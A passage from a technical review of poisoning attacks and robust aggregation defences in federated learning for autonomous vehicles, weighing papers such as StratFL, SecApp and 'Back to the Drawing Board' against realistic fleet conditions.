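A server could instead apply the principle to predictions, by running all the clients' models on its own camera images and flagging any client whose predicted paths fall outside the usual spread. The images wouldn't need correct paths attached, so they would be much easier to collect than a server validation set. But if the honest models disagreed about where the car would go, an attacker could shift its predictions within that disagreement undetected, just as the false examples go undetected in the noise. The server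 would also have to choose how much spread to allow. GLID's limit of three standard deviations was too loose to exclude a fifth of the clients acting together. A limit of half a standard deviation would exclude them, but also many honest clients.

The attack's design carries over more easily. FLStealth's $\kappa$ has the same problem that normalisation solves for $\alpha$. Dividing FLStealth's two terms by reference values from the current model would make results easier to compare across networks. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* tests neither FLStealth nor any other attack on model updates.

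Defences may also do harm in federated learning. In the FLStealth experiments, removing more clients than were malicious did no visible harm when the data was evenly divided, but it would presumably do more harm if the clients with the largest errors were honest cars on unusual roads.

### Attackers who wait

FLDetector (2022) averages the errors in its predictions of a client's updates over several rounds. Averaging smooths out the random variation of honest clients, but it also dilutes an occasional attack. Suppose an honest client's typical prediction error is 1 and a malicious update produces an error of 5. A client that attacks once in ten rounds produces two errors of 5, one in the round of the attack and one in the next, because the server then predicts from the malicious update. The average over ten rounds is (8 × 1 + 2 × 5) / 10 = 1.8, which may not stand out in a fleet whose honest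 cars differ from one another. FLDetector is older than FLStealth, but Garg and colleagues didn't test FLStealth against it.

Twarakavi and Nadendla (2026), in *StratFL*, call this behaviour covert model poisoning and treat it as a repeated game in which neither side sees the other's moves. In each round the attacker chooses a strength $a$ between 0 and 1, and its clients train with

$$(1 - 2a)\,g$$

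in place of the honest gradient $g$. At $a = 0$ the client behaves honestly, at 0.5 it returns the global model unchanged, and at 1 it moves in exactly the wrong direction. The server chooses a weight $s_k$ for each client $k$, to minimise the loss on its validation set. The attacker has clean data of its own and maximises

$$\text{loss of the global model} - \lambda \sum_{k} (1 - s_k)$$

where the sum covers the malicious clients. Each client that the server stops trusting costs the attacker up to $\lambda$.

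Neither the server nor the attacker can observe the other, so each infers what the other is doing from losses. The server's test assumes that honest training lowers the loss by at least 1%, and a client becomes more suspect if its model improves by less. The server averages this evidence over the last five rounds. The attacker estimates how much weight its models received by comparing their loss with that of the new global model. Both then adjust their choices by gradient steps.

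The formula for the server's belief seems to have the wrong sign. As printed, it assigns a high probability of being malicious to clients whose models improved. Even with the sign reversed, it would separate clients poorly, because it applies a sigmoid function to the difference in loss without rescaling it. If the previous loss was 0.50, an honest model with a loss of 0.45 would get a probability of 0.49, and a harmful one with a loss of 0.55 would get 0.51. In regression, the result would also depend on the units, so an increase in loss of 5 centimetres would give 0.51 if the loss is measured in metres and 0.99 if it is measured in centimetres. Twarakavi and Nadendla nevertheless report that the server's weights separated honest from malicious clients within ten rounds, which is hard to explain from the printed formulas.

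The StratFL experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 50 rounds and ten clients, of which one to nine were malicious. On MNIST, all the methods stayed around 99% accuracy with up to four malicious clients. With five, the median and the trimmed mean dropped to 10%, while StratFL stayed above 99% with up to seven. The paper claims an overall improvement of 10% in accuracy over existing methods without specifying the dataset, rival method or number of attackers. That figure can't apply to MNIST with up to four malicious clients, because the existing methods were already around 99% accurate there.

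When most clients were malicious, FLTrust did better than StratFL. Twarakavi and Nadendla attribute this to FLTrust's training on the server, which they think is unreasonable to assume for most systems. But StratFL also gives the server 1,000 clean, labelled images, so the two defences have much the same requirements.

The paper doesn't report how $a$ changed over the rounds, so it's also unclear whether the experiments included an attacker who waits between attacks. According to the paper, the attacker holds $a$ steady once the server's weights have settled. A better experiment would have used a fixed schedule, such as one full-strength attack every sixth round. If the server's test gave only a yes or no each round, the five-round average would then never exceed 0.2. The comparison left out FLDetector, so it doesn't show that StratFL catches attackers whom FLDetector misses. The experiments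 also left out FLStealth and tested only the weakened or reversed gradient.

Delaying an attack helps the attacker only if the server uses client history. Loss Defence and FedGreed test every model anew in each round, so even a perfect record does not affect how a client's model is judged.

### Driving agents and collisions

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, also use history, but that of the global model rather than of each client. Some of them had worked on the fake base stations of 2024. Their defence, SecApp, protects reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and learns from rewards and penalties instead of from correct answers. The agents control the acceleration of a car between two others, and they learn in a simulator built from drone recordings of a highway in Baltimore. Each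 agent sends the server a gradient, and the server combines them:

1. It keeps the gradients that have more than half of all the gradients within a distance $\psi$.
2. From these it picks the one closest to their mean as the centre.
3. It goes back to all the agents and averages every gradient $u_k$ that satisfies

$$\lVert u_k - u_{\text{prev}} \rVert \le \lambda\, \lVert u_{\text{centre}} - u_{\text{prev}} \rVert$$

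where $u_{\text{prev}}$ is the previous round's aggregated gradient. So SecApp does rely on updates looking alike, which is the property that FLStealth imitates.

Zhang and colleagues made two of ten agents malicious and measured how often the trained cars avoided a collision in more than 50,000 scenarios, leaving out those in which no action could have prevented one:

| Attack | Plain average | Median | Krum | FLTrust | SecApp |
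|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fake traffic injection | 12.5% | 14.0% | 11.0% | 12.9% | 100% |
| Min-Max | 12.7% | 100% | 1.7% | 10.2% | 100% |
| Min-Sum | 10.3% | 13.8% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 100% |
| "A Little Is Enough" | 11.5% | 10.2% | 27.3% | 100% | 100% |

SecApp had a perfect score under all thirteen attacks tested, three of which were backdoors. Its aggregation took 10 seconds over 2,000 rounds, compared with 48 seconds for FLTrust. The paper also reports how well the server identified attackers, which most papers don't. Across the eight main attacks, SecApp rejected between 0.4% and 3.8% of the honest agents and missed at most 2% of the malicious ones.

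Those detection rates are hard to reconcile with the rule. By default $\lambda$ is 10, so a gradient passes even if it is ten times as far from the previous aggregate as the centre is. A Min-Max gradient is no farther from any honest gradient than the largest distance between two honest gradients. If the centre is honest, the server could therefore reject a Min-Max gradient only if that largest distance were more than nine times the distance from the centre to the previous aggregate. With ordinary random noise the two distances should be similar, so the malicious gradients should nearly always pass, yet the reported miss rate for Min-Max is 1%.

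The defence is also sensitive to its settings. With $\lambda$ at 1, four of the eight main attacks brought the no-collision rate below 25%, and with $\lambda$ at 100, two of the eight brought it to 35% or less. The threshold $\psi$ worked at 1, but at 0.1 the rate fell to 82% even without an attack, and at 5 the defence failed to stop the Min-Sum attack. Suitable values depend on the size of the gradients, so a trajectory predictor would need different ones, and the operator would have to find them before knowing what form the attacks will take.

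The setting differs from trajectory prediction in other ways. The cars only speed up and brake, so there is no path to predict. Their network has about 134,000 parameters, far fewer than a model that processes camera images. In every method compared, the server also improves the global model in each round using its own simulated drives. Such a trustworthy simulator takes the place of clean recordings, but a server training a model to predict paths from real camera images may have no equivalent.

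A collision rate is closer to what people care about than an error in metres, but it can miss a small, lasting deterioration. In the main comparisons, every result was either 100% or below 30%, and a policy that brakes slightly late still scores 100% as long as it stops in time. An average displacement error would register the deterioration, but it wouldn't show whether anyone would have crashed. FLStealth was not among the thirteen attacks. To test it here, researchers would have to replace its prediction loss with the agent's reward. Its updates are of ordinary length, so they would probably satisfy a limit as loose as ten times the centre's distance.

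## 2022 to 2026: how much of the threat carries over to a real fleet

In the FLStealth experiments, four of the 40 cars were malicious. The same share of a fleet of a million would be 100,000 hacked cars, and anyone who controlled that many could cause trouble more directly than by sending bad updates to a prediction model. However, real cars drive on different roads, so their honest updates vary widely, which makes a malicious update harder to spot than in the experiments.

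### One hacked device in ten thousand

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, researchers from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google compared the assumptions in attack papers with conditions in deployed systems. The attack papers typically simulated 50 to 100 clients, used all of them in every round, and made 20% to 50% of them malicious. Deployed systems that train on personal devices have thousands to billions of clients and select a small fraction per round. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones.

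The researchers estimate that an attacker could realistically compromise at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device itself. At their estimate of about $25 per phone, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and 25% would cost over $6 billion. The attacker would also have to evade malware scans and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training code, and those engineers could earn more from bank fraud. An insider might compromise a double-digit percentage of clients, but would probably control the server too, in which case no defence on the server would help.

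Cars cost far more than phones, which strengthens the argument against an attacker who buys them. The argument is weaker against an attacker who finds a software flaw shared by a whole model line. However, that attacker might be able to alter the driving software directly, and would then have little reason to poison a prediction model. The two ceilings are informed guesses from surveys and discussions among experts, mostly about phones.

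The researchers then attacked three classifiers at these shares. With plain averaging, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

(For model poisoning on FEMNIST, the paper's results section gives a loss of about 2 points instead of 10.) With Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or a limit on the length of updates, the loss was at most about one point. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending poisoned models, there was no loss with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and the loss with the length limit was less than 5%. The length limit takes about as little computation as a plain average.

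The figures for plain averaging are less reassuring than they look, because they give the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. The attackers scaled up their updates by as much as $10^{20}$ against plain averaging, and according to the paper, a single such update ruins the model. Training on FEMNIST lasted 500 rounds with 50 clients per round, so if 0.01% of clients are malicious, the server has a 92% chance of selecting at least one attacker. Most of these runs probably ended with a useless model, and the table reports the best one before the collapse. Peak accuracy is a sensible measure for an operator who tests every global model and keeps the best, but it doesn't show that plain averaging is safe.

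### How often the server selects an attacker

Suppose 0.1% of a large fleet is malicious and the server picks 100 cars at random in each round. The chance that a round includes at least one malicious car is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

and the chance of at least two is about 0.5%. In 250 rounds, about 24 would include an attacker and only one or so would include two. At 0.01%, the chance of at least one falls to 1%.

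This would remove some of the weaknesses that FLStealth benefited from. A trimmed mean that drops two values at each end would receive updates from three or more attackers only about once in 6,700 rounds. LFR failed when two malicious updates partly cancelled each other, and two attackers would now be in the same round once in 200 rounds instead of once in four. About nine rounds in ten would have no attackers, so the honest clients could repair the model in those rounds.

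But the calculation assumes that malicious cars are no more likely to take part than honest ones. *Back to the Drawing Board* makes the same assumption about devices that drop out of a round. Honest cars are often parked without a connection, while an attacker can keep its cars online. Suppose a fleet of a million cars includes 1,000 malicious ones, and at a given moment all the malicious cars are available but only 1% of the honest ones are. The server chooses from 9,990 honest cars and 1,000 malicious ones, so the malicious share is 9.1%, almost as high as in the FLStealth experiments. If the server let each car join only once, the attacker could fill at most 1,000 of the 25,000 places in 250 rounds, or 4%.

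Sampling also offers no protection if the clients are companies, because such federations have at most about 100 members and all of them take part in every round. If ten car makers trained a model together, one compromised maker would be 10% of the clients. The researchers consider such an attack impractical, because the attacker would have to stay inside a professionally maintained system for a long time, and a company that cheated would breach its contract.

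### What uneven data does to the defences

Garg and colleagues divided their images among the cars at random, although they note that consecutive frames from a real drive share surroundings and weather. Xie and colleagues describe how city, suburban and motorway clients differ in traffic density, turns, junctions and merging lanes, and how drivers behave differently in snowy and warm regions.

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues shows how much such differences can help an attacker, though it doesn't test the sampling argument because every client took part in every round. On MNIST, with clients sending one gradient per round, accuracy without an attack averaged 96.9% across the defences on even data and 93.7% on uneven data. Min-Max lowered the average to 87.2% on even data and 27.6% on uneven data, and "A Little Is Enough" lowered it to 88.7% and 31.6%. Both attacks use the spread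 of honest updates to limit how far their own updates deviate, so they can deviate further when honest clients differ more.

The table shows the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 across the model poisoning attacks:

| Defence | One gradient, even data | One gradient, uneven data | Several local steps, even data | Several local steps, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 57.4% | 51.1% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
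| Length limit | 65.8% | 63.5% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 67.1% | 46.0% | 73.6% | 71.5% |
| Median | 71.4% | 61.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| DnC | 75.2% | 52.3% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| FLTrust | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.7% | 70.8% |

The last two columns don't really support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that almost no robust defence exists for uneven data. When clients trained for several steps before reporting, as cars would, the median and DnC each lost about one point with uneven data. The conclusion holds up better on MNIST, where the plain average, Multi-Krum, the median and DnC each lost between 18 and 40 points with uneven data under both training methods. FLTrust lost only 7 and 2.5 points there, but its server trained on data with the same distribution as the clients' data, which a car maker may not have.

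In another driving task, a large share of malicious clients did little damage under most attacks. Mia and Amini (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, trained a classifier of red, yellow and green traffic lights on 20 clients with uneven data, a quarter of them malicious. With FLTrust, FLAME, DnC or SignGuard as the defense, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point under each of seven attacks. Plain averaging stayed within 2 points of its normal 99.7% under six of them, and fell to 51.3% only when the attackers scaled up their updates. The task may be too easy for these results to carry over to trajectory prediction, where a model cannot get the answer exactly right 99.7% of the time.

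### Two clients on different roads

Any guarantee for robust aggregation needs a limit on how much honest updates differ. The usual assumption is that the variance of the honest gradients around their average never exceeds a constant $G^2$, whatever the current model is. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) used a two-client example in *Robust Distributed Learning* to show that this assumption fails for least-squares regression.

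Their example can describe two cars. A model predicts how far a car will drift from the centre of its lane as $\theta x$, where $x$ is the curvature of the road. The loss is half the squared error. The first car has one example from a bend ($x = 1$), where it didn't drift. The second has one from a straight road ($x = 0$), where it drifted by 1 metre. The first car's gradient is $\theta$. The second car's gradient is always zero, because changing $\theta$ can't change a prediction for a straight road:

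| θ | First car's gradient | Second car's gradient | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 2,500 |

No constant can bound this variance, because the gradient of a squared error grows with the error. The gradient of a linear classifier's usual loss stays bounded because a predicted probability can't be wrong by more than 1. FLStealth's L1 loss would also keep the gradients bounded in this linear example. The trajectory predictor HPNet is closer to the squared-error case, since Xie and colleagues trained it mainly on mean squared error.

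In the table, the variance always equals the square of the average gradient. Allouah and colleagues therefore use a limit that can grow with the average gradient. If $g_i$ is the gradient of honest client $i$, $\bar{g}$ is the honest average and $h$ is the number of honest clients, they require

$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i} \lVert g_i - \bar{g} \rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \bar{g} \rVert^2$$

The two cars satisfy this with $G = 0$ and $B^2 = 1$. For smooth, strongly convex losses (roughly, bowl-shaped ones with a single minimum) and any $G$ above zero, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee a limited error once the malicious share reaches

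$$\frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

This is the familiar 50% when $B = 0$, a third when $B^2 = 1$, and 10% when $B^2 = 8$.

The proof describes two situations that the server can't tell apart. In a fleet of 100 cars, for example, ten report that the model should predict a wide path on icy bends, and ten others report a narrow one. The remaining 80 have never driven on ice, so their gradients for this parameter are almost zero. One of the groups of ten is malicious, but the server can't know which, and any compromise may be badly wrong. Of the 90 honest cars, ten have a gradient $g$ and 80 have almost none. Their average is $g/9$, and their variance is eight times the square of that, so $B^2 = 8$ and the limit is exactly 10%. In this example, the guarantee ends when there are as many malicious cars as honest cars with relevant data.

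For a malicious share of 0.1% to reach the limit, $B^2$ would have to be 998, which in the icy-bend example means that only about one honest car in 1,000 has relevant data. This seems far-fetched for the average drive, but not for a rare combination of weather and road. A small malicious share could therefore matter more in unusual situations than its overall size suggests.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't predict that an attack will succeed at 10%. The theorem also concerns servers that know only what the clients send. A server with its own recordings of icy bends could probably tell which group was lying. In one experiment by Allouah and colleagues, ten honest clients each had examples of a single handwritten digit, and four robust rules failed once more than a quarter of all clients were malicious. In another, seven honest clients each had one data point for a linear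 regression, and a robust rule still trained the model successfully with three malicious clients.

Attackers may also slow training without stopping it. The upper bound derived by Allouah and colleagues implies that reaching the same accuracy could take 1.8 times as many steps with the best possible aggregation rule, a 5% malicious share and $B^2 = 8$. It is an open question whether this slowdown is unavoidable. An operator could easily mistake it for a sign that the task is hard.

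Nobody seems to have a reliable value of $B$ for a trajectory predictor. Xie and colleagues argue that a limit on gradient differences is "no longer feasible" for many transformer predictors, because their training depends heavily on the traffic density in each scene. If no finite $B$ exists, the theory gives no guarantee, whatever the share of malicious clients.

### What the server is allowed to see

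Garg and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server, which follows the rules but may try to learn what it can from the updates. A fleet that keeps its recordings in the cars for privacy may also want to hide the individual updates, since they can reveal information about the recordings. Secure aggregation hides them by revealing only their sum to the server.

In a simple version, each pair of cars agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Three cars with updates of 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1 might then send 4.0, −4.1 and 3.1. The server learns nothing useful from any one of these numbers, but they add up to 3.0, so it still gets the correct average of 1.0.

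The server then can't run Krum, the median, FLTrust or Loss Defence, which all need individual updates. It can test the new global model on its validation set, but it can't tell which cars damaged the model. Even a length limit is hard to enforce, because a malicious car could ignore it unless the protocol forced each car to prove that its update was short enough. The server could have the cars aggregate in small groups and test each group's average, but a group of ten would dilute one attacker's deviation to a tenth.

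Secure multiparty computation avoids this problem by having several computers jointly carry out the aggregation rule without any of them seeing the updates. Mia and Amini ran FLTrust this way with four protocols and found that the model took longer to converge, both with FLTrust and with plain averaging. FLTrust needs only one comparison per client, but Loss Defence would have to run every client's network on the validation images inside the protocol, which would presumably be much slower. So the kind of defence that worked best against FLStealth may also be the hardest to combine with hidden updates.

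### From a worse model to a worse drive

A poisoned global model won't necessarily be installed in cars. *Back to the Drawing Board* assumes that the model a device trains is separate from the one it uses, so an operator has time to test a new version before installing it. If a fleet works this way, a model with an error in the billions would fail the first test. The attacker would have ruined a training run, and could perhaps ruin more, but wouldn't have changed how any car drives.

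A small deterioration is harder to catch. The researchers point out that a company whose model could have reached 85% accuracy may believe that 78% to 82% is the best possible, because it has no better model for comparison. A maker that installs a new model only if it beats the current one has at least some protection. An attack could still hold back improvements, but the released model would not get worse, at least on the test data.

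A larger test set can reveal smaller rises in error. Suppose the errors on single images have a standard deviation about as large as their mean. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of the average is about 1% of the mean, so a 5% rise would be clear. If only 100 of those images show snow, the standard error for snowy roads is about 10%, and a 15% rise there could be due to chance. Testing both models on the same images would reduce this uncertainty, but not for conditions missing from the test set. The dataset used to test FLStealth shows that validation data can be collected on a large scale, but its European roads would be a poor test for a fleet in India.

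Whether a worse prediction changes what the car does depends on the rest of the system. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres on either side. If an attack added 16 centimetres to the predicted path's error everywhere, the car would still be in its lane. But the average increase would also be 16 centimetres if the attack added 3.2 metres on 5% of the images and nothing on the rest. A planner that also uses lane markings and radar might reject a path that far off, while a car that follows the prediction directly would leave the lane. In some applications, such as turn-signal prediction, a wrong answer may be only a nuisance.

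### Pilots and production

*Back to the Drawing Board* cites three production systems that use federated learning: Google's keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit scoring at the Chinese bank WeBank. The evidence for vehicles is about earlier stages of development. In 2024 Garg and colleagues described Toyota and Ford as "exploring" federated learning, which suggests research or pilots rather than models that customers' cars train every day. Xie and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, federated trajectory prediction for real-world connected and autonomous vehicles "remains largely unexplored".

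A carmaker moving from a pilot to production could still choose how many cars to select per round, how often one car may join, and whether the server sees individual updates. But it shouldn't simply copy the early production systems. According to *Back to the Drawing Board*, those systems aggregated updates only by plain averaging, so they lacked even the limit on update length that the paper recommends.
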